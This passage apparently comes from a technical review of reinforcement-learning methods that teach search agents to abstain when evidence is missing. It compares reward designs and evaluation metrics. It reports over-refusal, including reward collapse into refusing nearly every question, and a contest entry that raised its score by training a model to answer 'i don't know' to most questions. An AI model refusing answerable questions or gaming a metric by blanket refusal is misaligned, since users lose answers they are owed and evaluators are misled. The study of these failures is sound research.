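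The third version used only supervised training, with refusal sessions written by a stronger model. A 10% share gave the best trade-off in the study, reducing wrong answers by 10.4 points and right answers by half a point. Larger shares produced no lasting increase in refusals and reduced right answers further.

After supervised training at a 10% share, the agent declined 22.8% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions but only 5.8% of MuSiQue questions, even though it got far fewer MuSiQue questions right. It had probably learned to decline the same types of question as its teacher, which aren't necessarily the ones it would get wrong itself. Reinforcement learning without a cold start instead led to the most refusals on the hardest set.

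Zhang and colleagues' cold start contained no refusals, so their results can't show how an agent that had already trained on some would respond. An obvious next experiment is to make 10% of the cold-start sessions refusals and then vary the share during reinforcement learning. The EchoSpec team used a similar combination, with abstentions in about 7% of its example sessions, and its agents learned to abstain.

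### What a percentage counts

The most precise recommendation available looks like the 22% share of unanswerable examples in *FinRAG-12B*. Katerenchuk and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with shares from 10% to 30%, in steps of two percentage points. They report that 22% gave the best balance, and that above 26% the model answered far fewer of the questions it should have answered. Each unanswerable example pairs a real customer question with passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, much like what a search agent sees when evidence is missing.

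But the published counts don't match a 22% share. Of the 98,648 training examples, 17,795 are unanswerable, which is 18%. Dividing by the 80,853 answerable examples instead gives 22%, so the reported figure is probably a ratio of unanswerable to answerable examples. If the whole sweep used this ratio, unanswerable examples made up about 9% to 23% of the data, and the trouble began at about 21%.

The training also had two stages, and all the unanswerable examples were in the second, where they made up 46% of the examples. Someone who copies the 22% figure could therefore end up with less than half the concentration used in that stage.

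The order of the data mattered at least as much as its proportions. Katerenchuk and colleagues compared four ways of using the data, scoring each on a test of 258 questions. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Training data | Refusals | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| External data only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal data only | 45 | 24 | 21 |
| Everything mixed together | 120 | 47 | 73 |
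| External first, then internal | 34 | 19 | 15 |

Training on all the examples mixed together produced three and a half times as many refusals as training on the same examples in two stages. The mixed run also gave much worse answers, scoring 3.28 out of 10 for quality against 5.91, so something besides the share had probably gone wrong.

The counts also cast doubt on how well the chosen recipe works. If one model correctly refused 47 questions, the test must contain at least 47 unanswerable ones, or 18% of the total. The two-stage model correctly refused 19, at most 40% of them. Katerenchuk and colleagues say GPT-4.1 refuses too often because it declined 20.2% of the questions, but that is close to the share that has no answer. To tell whether a model refuses too often, one also needs to know how many of its refusals were correct.

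A small test can't support two-point steps either. If the sweep used these 258 questions, a refusal rate of 12% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The result is only precise enough to support "around a fifth of the data."

Other percentages also need careful reading. The 37.5% in *Omni-Persona* corresponds to 0.6 unanswerable questions for each answerable one. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made 25% of their maths problems unanswerable, but their training data also included trivia and long-form questions, so the unanswerable maths problems were a smaller share of the whole.

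### Why the results disagree

Zhang and colleagues' two agents got different results mostly because they began with different abstention rates. At the rate the BAPO team measured for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nearly every group of 16 attempts contains an abstention for training to reinforce. The cold-started agent began at 0.0%, so its groups hardly ever contained one. A shortage of abstentions probably also held back Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Tripling the number of unanswerable problems gave that model more chances to produce its first few refusals, and each rewarded refusal made another more likely.

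Starting accuracy sets the upper limit on the share of unanswerable questions. The search agent without a cold start reached 47% accuracy with no unanswerable questions. Even at that accuracy, a 30% share was close to the limit, and early in training it was probably above it.

The reward can change that limit a lot. Zhou and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct abstention and up to 2 for a correct answer, with one point for an exact match and up to one for overlapping words. On the easier half of the data, their trained model earns about 1.0 point per question. At a 50% share, refusing everything earns 0.5 on average. Answering everything earns the trained model about the same, and a weaker model at the start of training earns less. At 12.4%, refusing everything earns only 0.12, compared with almost 0.9 for answering everything. Given this reward, ignoring abstention at the smaller share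 and abstaining on everything at the larger one are roughly what one would expect.

*Omni-Persona* shows how much the reward matters when the share of unanswerable questions stays the same. That share was 37.5% in every run, but three reward and penalty settings produced abstention rates of 8.4%, 26.7% and 28.8% on unanswerable test questions. Removing a separate reward for identifying the right person's profile raised the 26.7% rate to 61.3%. The untrained model had abstained on 39.6%, so the team's preferred training recipe lowered abstention despite a share that Song and colleagues' results would suggest is ample.

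Liang and colleagues found a similar effect from the penalty for declining an answerable question. With a penalty of 1, their model declined 20.4% of answerable questions and its accuracy was 57.2%. With the same mix and no penalty, it declined 36.2% and its accuracy was 46.1%. A share taken from one study is therefore of little use with another study's reward.

The kind of question matters because it determines how well the model can tell from the text whether a question is answerable. After training on maths problems of which 50% were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B still got about 45% of the ordinary problems right, even though refusing every problem would have received more reward than answering every one. It could learn to refuse unanswerable problems and still solve ordinary ones because the text of a maths problem shows whether a condition is missing. Search results are a much less reliable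 guide to whether evidence is missing.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested four models on legal questions with inadequate sources. The models readily rejected random off-topic passages but were often fooled by passages that a search engine had retrieved for the question. An experiment that uses only off-topic passages will therefore make a given share of unanswerable questions look more effective than it is.

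Differences in testing account for the rest. Song and colleagues' 10% share seems to do little harm partly because they didn't test the agent on ordinary factual questions. Zhang and colleagues' 20% share seems to do a lot of harm partly because they didn't test the agent on unanswerable questions, where it could have shown a benefit.

### Choosing a share with a small sweep

No published share can be copied directly, so a builder has to try a few. The following procedure assumes that each question comes in two versions, one with its evidence intact and one with it deleted.

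1. **Fix everything else.** Settle the reward, the prompt, the cold start and the length of training before the sweep, because changing any of them can change the best share. Count the share as a percentage of all the questions used in reinforcement learning. Keep the total constant by replacing answerable questions, and add one control run in which the largest group of replaced questions is simply missing.

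2. **Test the starting model.** Run it on at least 500 pairs, and record its accuracy and how often it abstains on each version. If it almost never abstains, deal with that first. Refusals in about 10% of the cold-start sessions are a reasonable starting point, given Zhang and colleagues' supervised results. An example in the prompt may also work: Liang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2% with five worked examples, only one of which was unanswerable.

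3. **Train at 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%.** Add 30% only if the model is accurate enough that refusing everything would still earn less than answering. Use the model that will be deployed, since the share that was enough for a 7-billion-parameter model did almost nothing for one with 1.5 billion. Song and colleagues needed about 150 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for 200 steps with a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model. Four such runs take about 600 hours, and a search agent will need more because its sessions are longer.

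4. **Compare whole curves.** Models often learn to refuse before they learn to answer. Wang and colleagues saw wrong answers on trivia questions drop sharply in the first 40 steps, while accuracy rose mainly afterwards. A sweep that stops at step 40 could make every share look too cautious. But Song and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 150 steps before its refusal rate levelled off, so a short run can also make a good share look too small. Save a checkpoint every 20 steps or so and continue until both abstention rates are steady.

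5. **Look at which questions the agent newly refuses.** Take the intact questions that the agent answered at one share and declined at the next. Work out how many of them it had got right, and compare that with its accuracy on everything it answered at the lower share. If the two figures are about equal, the extra refusals are close to random and the share has gone too high.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) applies this check to prompts. Adding an unanswerable example to the prompt caused 272 new refusals of answerable questions across 13 models. Before the example was added, the models' answers to those questions had an average overlap score of 0.70 with the reference, compared with 0.75 for the questions they continued to answer. That difference is too small to show that the models were refusing the questions they had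 answered less well.

6. **Score each run for the expected users.** Let v be the proportion of users' questions that have no answer, and h the harm of a wrong answer when a right one is worth 1. On answerable questions, R is the rate of right answers and W the rate of wrong ones. G is the rate of guesses on unanswerable questions. The average value of a response is then

    (1 − v) × (R − h × W) − v × h × G

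The choice between Liang and colleagues' two models depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The model trained without unanswerable data answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly and 32.0% incorrectly, and it gave an answer to 95.6% of unanswerable ones. For the model trained with unanswerable data, the figures were 57.2%, 22.4% and 31.9%. If 10% of users' questions have no answer and a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the average value per question is 0.22 for the first model and 0.28 for the second, so the second is better. If a wrong answer does only a quarter as much harm, the values are 0.51 and 0.46, and the first is better. The two models are equal when a wrong answer does about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

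7. **Repeat the best run and its nearest neighbour with new random seeds.** EchoSpec's three runs of one recipe ended as much as 11 points apart in abstention, so a gap of a few points between two single runs means little. If the ranking holds, try a share between the two, and test the final choice on questions that played no part in the sweep. If it doesn't hold, prefer the smaller share, which leaves more answerable questions to practise on.

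## Setting the incentive question by question

Adjusting the share of unanswerable questions changes the incentive to abstain across the whole training set, but an agent's chance of being right varies from question to question. Several teams therefore reward "I don't know" more on questions the agent usually gets wrong and less on those it usually gets right. An agent can learn to abstain this way without seeing any unanswerable questions, though it may not learn to notice when evidence is missing.

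### Why one fixed reward fails

The simplest alternative to adding unanswerable questions is to give every abstention the same small reward. Zhang and colleagues tried this on answerable questions, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Training | Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cold start | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| No cold start | 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
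| No cold start | 0.2 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| After a cold start | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| After a cold start | 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| After a cold start | 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| After a cold start | 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| After a cold start | 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |

Without a cold start, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining was enough to make the agent refuse practically everything, even though answering earns more on average whenever the agent has more than a 5% chance of being right. This probably happened because dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel out the reward's size. If one of 16 attempts abstains and the other 15 are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of +3.87 whether it earned 0.05 or 0.5.

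After a cold start, the agent didn't collapse. As the reward rose from 0 to 0.6, its precision rose from 55.9% to 75.0%, but its accuracy fell from 55.2% to 43.8%. Raising the reward to 0.8 lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points without improving precision.

Zhang and colleagues criticize the fixed reward because it doesn't account for how much questions differ in difficulty. In principle this shouldn't matter, since an agent that accurately estimates its chance of being right would answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones under any fixed reward. The practical reason to vary the reward is that training with a fixed one often doesn't produce such an agent.

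### Estimating ability before training

Zhang and colleagues' own method is AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning). Before training, a version of the agent that never abstains attempts each question several times, and p is the fraction it gets right. The reward for abstaining on that question is then

abstention reward = 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

The exponent γ, which the team calls the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Refusing is easier than searching, and a low γ offsets this by shrinking the reward for abstaining.

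The perfume question got two right answers in eight attempts, so p is 0.25. With γ at 1, abstaining earns 0.75 and answering earns 0.25 on average, so the agent should abstain. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns 1 − 0.25^0.2, or about 0.24, which is slightly less than the average for answering.

The next table shows the results after a cold start. Answering earns more than not answering when the chance of being right is above the value in the break-even column, which is calculated from the formula.

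| Courage (γ) | Break-even chance | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 38.2% | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |
| 0.25 | 27.6% | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 24.5% | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| 0.125 | 18.8% | 54.5% | 33.0% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |

The team prefers a setting of 0.2 for AWA-RL. Compared with no abstention reward, it raised precision from 55.9% to 66.2% and lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fairer comparison is with a fixed reward of 0.2, which produced almost the same rate of wrong answers but 4.1 points lower accuracy. At stricter settings, AWA-RL's advantage over a fixed reward shrinks to about one point of accuracy at the same error rate, a difference that could be due to chance.

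The average also hides a difference between datasets. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA but hardly changed on MuSiQue. The agent declined 34.1% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and only 13.7% of the MuSiQue ones, although it was much less accurate on MuSiQue. So its refusals didn't match its ability across datasets, even though the reward was meant to make them do so.

AWA-RL also corrects the reward for abstaining during training. The formula implies an abstention rate for each batch of questions, equal to 1 minus the average of p^γ. If the agent abstains more often than that, the reward falls towards −1, and if it abstains less often, the reward rises towards 1. For example, if the implied rate is 20% and the agent abstains in 40% of its attempts, the reward on the perfume question drops from 0.24 to −0.07, so "I don't know" earns less than a wrong answer. If the agent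 abstains in only 10%, the reward rises to 0.62. The software smooths the measured rate over several steps so that one unusual batch has little effect.

This correction may prevent the collapse. In a group with no right answers, normalisation cancels the size of the abstention reward but not its sign, so a negative reward still discourages abstention. Without a cold start, AWA-RL with γ at 0.2 ended with 45.9% right answers and 24.6% abstentions, whereas every positive fixed reward had led to near-total refusal. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the formula without the correction, so the correction's effect can't be separated from that of the rest of the formula.

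Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KARL* that estimates made before training become outdated as the model improves. In AWA-RL, the correction would then keep pushing the agent towards an abstention rate that suited a weaker version of it.

### Estimating ability during training

Group-relative training makes several attempts at each question, so those attempts can be used to estimate whether the model can answer it. In BAPO (Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization), Liu and colleagues add 0.5 to the reward for "I don't know" only if no attempt in the group is right. KARL applies a harsher version of the same idea to factual questions that a model answers from memory, without a search tool.

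| Group | Response | Reward in BAPO | Reward in KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt is right | Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| At least one attempt is right | Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| At least one attempt is right | "I don't know" | 0 | −1 |
| No attempt is right | Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| No attempt is right | "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 |

(BAPO also gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference. A builder who copies the rule should let a judge model decide whether any attempt is right, or a wrong answer that shares a few characters with the reference could block the reward.)

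The rule removes the reward for abstaining if any attempt succeeds, but this safeguard works only if the agent answers in enough of the attempts. If the agent has a 25% chance of getting the perfume question right and answers in all seven other attempts, all seven answers are wrong 13% of the time. Abstaining in BAPO then earns an average of 0.5 × 0.13, or about 0.07, compared with 0.25 for answering. If the agent abstains in six of those seven attempts, the one remaining answer is wrong 75% of the time. Abstaining then earns an average of 0.375, which is more than answering earns, even though the agent's ability hasn't changed.

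When seven other attempts all answer, answering generally earns more reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 15% in BAPO or 20% in KARL. When only one other attempt answers, those thresholds rise to 33% and 50%. Abstention can therefore lead to more abstention, and both teams found that they had to limit it early in training.

Liu and colleagues use two safeguards:

- **Timing.** At first the abstention reward is off, and it comes on only when fewer than 5% of responses are "I don't know". Once the validation score has stopped improving for five steps, the reward stays on. From then on, the software also resamples a group up to twice if it contains neither a right answer nor an abstention.
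- **Variety of answers.** In this later stage, the reward is off for any question on which the group of eight gives at least four different answers, because the team takes variety as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

Their tests on a 3-billion-parameter model show how much each part matters.

| Reward | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with nothing for abstaining | 45.1% | 0% |
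| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 16.8% |
| BAPO without the variety check | 43.3% | 20.4% |
| BAPO without either safeguard | 37.8% | 35.2% |
| 0.5 for every "I don't know" | 30.6% | 53.1% |

The timing rule matters most. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model, abstention fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps while the agent learned to search, then rose to more than 25%. The small early allowance is also necessary. When Liu and colleagues set the 5% limit to zero, the 3-billion-parameter model stopped abstaining during the first stage and never started again.

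The variety check is harder to justify, because four different answers in eight attempts could come from guessing as well as exploration. An agent whose evidence is missing will probably name several cities, and the check would then remove the reward on questions where abstaining is right. The check added only 1.5 points of accuracy, so a builder who adds questions with deleted evidence should try leaving it out.

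Compared with the ordinary reward, BAPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average precision from 51.7% to 57.8%, while accuracy fell from 51.7% to 50.5%. The test had only 725 questions, so the drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but the gain in precision also appeared at the two other model sizes.

### What KARL adds about collapse

To find which groups of responses drive a model towards refusal, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question and set aside the groups that can't affect abstention, such as those with eight identical outcomes. The most common remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstention gets a positive advantage in every such group, so early training pushes the model towards refusal before it has learned to answer more questions. The team calls this the "abstention trap".

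They saw this happen with TruthRL's fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. With 128 or 256, accuracy still dropped early, but less severely. Batch size may partly explain why some teams report total collapse under this reward and others don't.

KARL avoids the trap by training in two stages. In the first, half of the questions have the ordinary reward of 1 or 0, which gives no signal in a group of wrong answers and abstentions, and the other half have the KARL reward. In the second stage, which begins halfway through training, every question has the KARL reward. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions were:

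| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that, compared with the untrained model, KARL reduced wrong answers by 38.6 points and raised accuracy by 4.0. Compared with the ordinary reward, however, KARL lowered right answers by 13.6 points and wrong answers by 27.0. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good.

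When the team used only the ordinary reward in the first stage, the finished model never abstained, just as in BAPO without its early allowance. The difficulty of the training questions also mattered. When the team trained on easy questions, which the untrained model got right about 90% of the time, the finished model abstained on 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong. With hard questions, which the untrained model got right about 10% of the time, it abstained on 38.6%. So a builder who uses an ability-based reward still has to choose a mix of questions, but now by the share the agent fails rather than the share that are unanswerable.

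Reducing the number of attempts per question from eight to four lowered KARL's accuracy from 42.7% to 32.2% and raised abstention to 56.8%. A model with a 25% chance of being right fails all four attempts 32% of the time but all eight only 10% of the time, so using too few attempts makes many questions look impossible when they aren't. Sixteen attempts brought no improvement over eight.

*TIAR* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a sliding scale. Abstaining earns 1 if all the attempts that give an answer are wrong, 0 if half are right, and −1 if all are right. A lucky guess then lowers the reward for abstaining instead of removing it. With 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the break-even chance of being right is still 50%, as in TruthRL. The scale changes how strongly training pushes the agent to answer above that point and abstain below it. A builder who wants the agent to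 attempt questions it has a 25% chance of getting right would have to shift the scale.

### Rewarding abstention when the evidence is missing

EchoSpec bases the reward on the evidence instead of on the agent's record. Yang and colleagues train on several versions of each question, which differ only in what the searchable collection contains. The table shows these versions for a question about Britney Spears's birthplace. It also gives each version's share of attempts during reinforcement learning, calculated from the paper's settings.

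| Version of the collection | Response to reward | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | McComb | 50% |
| Extra pages repeat a false claim that she was born in Houston | McComb | 20% |
| Extra pages repeat the true claim | McComb | 7.5% |
| Extra paraphrases of the key passage | McComb | 5% |
| The key passage itself now gives Houston | Houston | 5% |
| The key passage and its duplicates are gone | Abstain | 12.5% |

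The question is the same in all of these, so an agent can't earn reward on every one by judging how hard the question is. It has to find the key passage and base its response on it, or abstain if it can't find one. Abstention is the target in 12.5% of attempts, which is within the range that teams have tried with separately written unanswerable questions.

Training begins with a cold start, in which a 32-billion-parameter model solves the questions with a hint that names the articles to look for. The team then removes the hint from these sessions and trains the agent on them. During reinforcement learning, the agent earns a bonus for retrieving the key passage and the articles that lead to it. The bonus doesn't depend on the agent's final answer, so it encourages searching without favoring either guessing or abstaining.

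The main purpose of EchoSpec is to stop agents from believing a false claim because many pages repeat it. With eight false pages in the collection, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model abandoned 58.8% of the answers it had previously got right, compared with 28.9% for the trained agent. The effect on abstention was less uniform. The next table gives abstention rates with the evidence deleted.

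| Base model | Untrained | After the cold start | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% | 25.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2% | 33.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 24.7% | 52.5% |

Match-only training had left abstention at about 5% or less in all three models, so EchoSpec clearly preserves it. It is less certain that the agent abstains on the right questions. The trained Llama agent abstained 27.5 points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact, but for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent the gap was only 9.8 points, the top of the range that Yang and colleagues measured before such training. Some of the Qwen agent's abstentions on intact questions are justified, since it got only about 27% of those questions right. Even so, with the same data and reward, the Llama agent learned to recognise missing evidence much better than the Qwen agent did,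 and the Llama result comes from a single run.

Across seven ordinary question sets, the Qwen agent had higher precision than Search-R1 (47.1% compared with 38.4%) but lower accuracy (34.9% compared with 38.4%). When the team raised the limit from four searches to eight, abstention on deleted questions rose from 37.6% to 43.6%, with no loss of accuracy on intact ones.

### A weak agent or a missing answer

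One objection to AWA-RL, BAPO and KARL is that they base the reward for abstaining on the agent's ability rather than on whether the answer is missing. If an agent fails all eight attempts at a four-step MuSiQue question, BAPO rewards "I don't know" even though all the passages needed to answer it are present. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) acknowledges that its own model also abstains on answerable problems that are too hard for it, such as a very difficult maths problem.

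Abstaining on a hard question is often the right response for the user, and it isn't over-refusal. It does harm during training, because an agent that abstains early has no successful searches to reinforce and so doesn't learn to answer questions that were merely hard. In the BAPO tests, the 3-billion-parameter model ended 7.3 points less accurate than under the ordinary reward when trained without the safeguards, but only 0.3 points less accurate with them. Careful timing can therefore largely control this risk.

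The reward for abstaining doesn't depend on what the agent found, and this problem is harder to fix. In BAPO, an attempt that retrieves the key passage and then abstains earns the same reward as one that abstains after searching well and finding nothing. AWA-RL adds a separate reward for citing passages that support the answer, but its reward for abstaining still doesn't depend on the search results. An agent can therefore collect much of the abstention reward by learning which topics or question types it usually fails on. Zhang and colleagues note that if a model knows less about minority cultures or less widely spoken languages, the reward will unfairly encourage it to decline questions about them more often.

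The only direct test of whether an ability-based reward teaches an agent to notice missing evidence is inconclusive. Yang and colleagues ran the released AWA-RL agent on deleted questions, where it never abstained with four searches and abstained at most 0.6% of the time with eight. But in their tests it also abstained on only 0.2% to 1.1% of ordinary questions, while Zhang and colleagues report 19.2% at their preferred setting. Yang and colleagues used tighter limits than Zhang and colleagues, who allowed up to 20 rounds and five passages per search. The released agent evidently did not behave as it had in the original experiments, so its failure on deleted questions is weak evidence about the method.

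Zhang and colleagues argue that synthetic unanswerable questions reflect their makers' assumptions about what can't be answered, and that these assumptions transfer poorly to models with different abilities. Their evidence, the mixing experiment, is weak because the two agents started with different abstention rates, which could explain the result whatever the questions were like.

EchoSpec better supports part of this objection. Yang and colleagues tested their agent on false pages written by the model family that had written the training pages, and on false pages from a different family. When the 7-billion-parameter agent missed the key passage, it abstained 30.6% of the time among the familiar pages but only 15.2% among the unfamiliar ones, so it had partly learned one generator's style. On deleted questions, which contain no generated text, it abstained 37.5% of the time in one test set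 and 37.6% in the other.

The objection therefore applies more to written or generated material than to deletion. When a passage is deleted from the collection, no agent can find it there, however able the agent is. The builder only has to adjust for each model by excluding questions it can answer from memory. Deleted evidence is thus the better basis for teaching a search agent to abstain, while a reward based on the agent's ability is better suited to limiting errors on answerable questions that remain too hard for it.

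### Costs and uses

The methods differ greatly in how many search sessions they need. These figures are calculated from the published settings.

| Method | Attempts during reinforcement learning | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| AWA-RL | 400,000 | A pass over the training questions beforehand, or 80,000 sessions at 16 attempts each |
| BAPO | 80,000 | Up to 16 further attempts at a question when none succeeds or abstains |
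| KARL | 153,600, without search | None |
| EchoSpec | 28,800 | About 39,600 sessions to make the cold start, plus generated pages and deletion checks |

AWA-RL suits a developer who wants to control the abstention rate predictably with one setting, γ. Its abstention rates settled within 20 to 30 steps at levels that depended on γ. Many teams already run a preliminary pass to remove questions that are too easy or too hard, and the same attempts can supply p, which reduces the extra work AWA-RL requires.

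BAPO is easier to add to an existing group-relative setup because it needs no preliminary pass or labels, but it does need a starting model that sometimes abstains. The resampling is optional. Without it, accuracy on the 3-billion-parameter model was 43.4% instead of 44.8%, and abstention was nearly the same. KARL's harsher rewards may suit uses where errors do serious harm, but nobody has yet shown how they work with a search tool.

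EchoSpec's full training took about two hours on four data-centre graphics processors, so the main effort is in preparing the data. A builder must control the collection and have questions whose key passages are known, which rules out most questions taken from user logs. A builder who has only log questions of this kind will have to use an ability-based reward.

None of this is possible for a model whose weights the developer can't change. *Search Engines Never Say No* tests an alternative in which the search tool returns a refusal when the evidence is missing. Among the agents that obeyed the refusal, including Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, made-up answers fell by 84% with no loss of accuracy on answerable questions. But Search-R1 invented search results, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. The experiment also relied on advance knowledge of which passages were missing,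 while a real search tool would have to detect missing evidence on its own.

Developers who can train the agent could combine the two approaches by running matched pairs under BAPO's rule, although none of these teams tested that. On the deleted version, no attempt can find the answer, so abstaining earns 0.5 without any label. On the intact version, one right attempt removes that reward, so the agent learns from the difference to look at the evidence. If the agent fails every attempt at the intact version too, abstaining earns the same on both, and the agent learns only that the question is hard. Such pairs are better held back until the agent can sometimes solve the intact version.

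## Testing a trained agent for both guessing and over-refusal

A trained agent can fail by guessing when there is no answer or by declining questions it could have answered. Many common measures detect only one of these faults, and some give a high score to an agent that refuses everything. Changing the share of unanswerable questions in the test can also reverse the ranking of two agents.

### The measures and their blind spots

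A quick way to understand a measure is to calculate the score it would give an agent that refuses every question. In this table, u is the share of test questions that are unanswerable.

| Measure | Formula | Score for refusing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ all questions | 0 |
| Precision | right answers ÷ attempted questions | undefined |
| Answer accuracy | right answers ÷ answerable questions | 0 |
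| Abstention accuracy, also called refusal recall | abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ unanswerable questions | 100% |
| Refusal precision | abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all abstentions | u |
| Refusal F1 | 2 × refusal precision × refusal recall ÷ (refusal precision + refusal recall) | 2u ÷ (1 + u) |
| Overall correctness | (right answers + abstentions on unanswerable questions) ÷ all questions | u |
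| CRAG score | (perfect answers + 0.5 × acceptable answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions | 0 |

The same check is worth doing for any ready-made combined score, such as AWA-RL's RA-F1 or BAPO's reliability score, before using it to choose between agents.

For CRAG, Yang and colleagues give 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. A missing answer can be "I don't know", a request for clarification or a system error such as an empty response. An agent that crashes therefore scores the same as one that searches carefully and reports that it found nothing.

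*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports answer accuracy and abstention accuracy separately, and in places also their average. The two figures don't depend on the proportion of answerable questions in the test, as long as the questions of each kind stay similar. The share of answerable questions that an agent declines is a useful third figure, but only as an upper limit on over-refusal, because the agent would have answered some of those questions incorrectly.

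### Three agents on three tests

Suppose three agents behave as follows. The numbers are invented, but the selective agent is roughly what a successful training run might produce.

| Agent | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstains | Unanswerable: guesses | Unanswerable: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
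| Selective | 44% | 20% | 36% | 30% | 70% |

Each agent takes three 200-question tests, in which 0%, 25% and 50% of the questions are unanswerable. Each cell below lists the three results in that order. The CRAG scores count every right answer as "perfect".

| Measure | Always answers | Always refuses | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% / 37.5% / 25% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 44% / 33% / 22% |
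| Precision | 50% / 37.5% / 25% | undefined | 68.8% / 59.5% / 46.8% |
| Overall correctness | 50% / 37.5% / 25% | 0% / 25% / 50% | 44% / 50.5% / 57% |
| CRAG score | 0 / −0.25 / −0.50 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.24 / 0.11 / −0.03 |
| Refusal F1 | – / 0% / 0% | – / 40% / 66.7% | – / 50.4% / 68.0% |

The agent that never abstains always has the highest accuracy. It has the highest overall correctness only on the first test, and by the third it scores below the agent that refuses everything. The selective agent has the highest CRAG score on the first two tests, but the agent that refuses everything has the highest on the third, because the selective agent gives more wrong responses (50) than right ones (44). On the balanced test, the selective agent's refusal F1 is barely higher than that of the agent that refuses everything, and the two would have tied if the selective agent had abstained on 68% of the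 unanswerable questions instead of 70%.

A test with no unanswerable questions also can't show whether an agent abstains because evidence is missing. A hypothetical fourth agent has learned to decline certain topics and never checks for evidence. It responds exactly like the selective agent to answerable questions but abstains on only 36% of unanswerable ones. On the first test, it gets the same score as the selective agent on every measure.

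A test with only unanswerable questions has the opposite weakness. An agent that refuses every question scores 100% and the selective agent scores 70%, and the scores don't show that the first agent is useless.

### The same reversals in published results

Adding retrieval to GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy on CRAG from 33.5% to 43.6%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers from 13.5% to 30.1%. As a result, the model's CRAG score fell from 20.0 to 13.4 (out of 100). Retrieval helped overall only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

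Similar scores can also come from very different behaviour. Yang and colleagues scored ChatGPT Plus at 41.5 and Meta's system at 41.4, but ChatGPT Plus left 1.9% of questions unanswered and got 25.0% wrong, while Meta's system left 21.8% unanswered and got 16.0% wrong. When the team reweighted the question types to match real traffic, Meta's system rose to 50.5 and ChatGPT Plus barely changed, at 41.8. ChatGPT Plus then ranked last of the five systems, behind Perplexity, which it had beaten by 6.6 points under equal weights.

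A contest based on CRAG shows how much refusal can help a model's score under this rule. In *Honest AI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after replacing most of the reference answers with "i don't know". They kept the original answers only for false-premise questions, comparisons and yes-or-no questions. The model made little use of the search results, yet it scored 0.096 on the contest's test, and the team won the false-premise category in one task. An ordinary Llama 3 model with retrieval had scored −0.32 in the team's trial on finance questions. A developer who read only the final score might not notice that the higher-scoring model had learned to decline most kinds of question.

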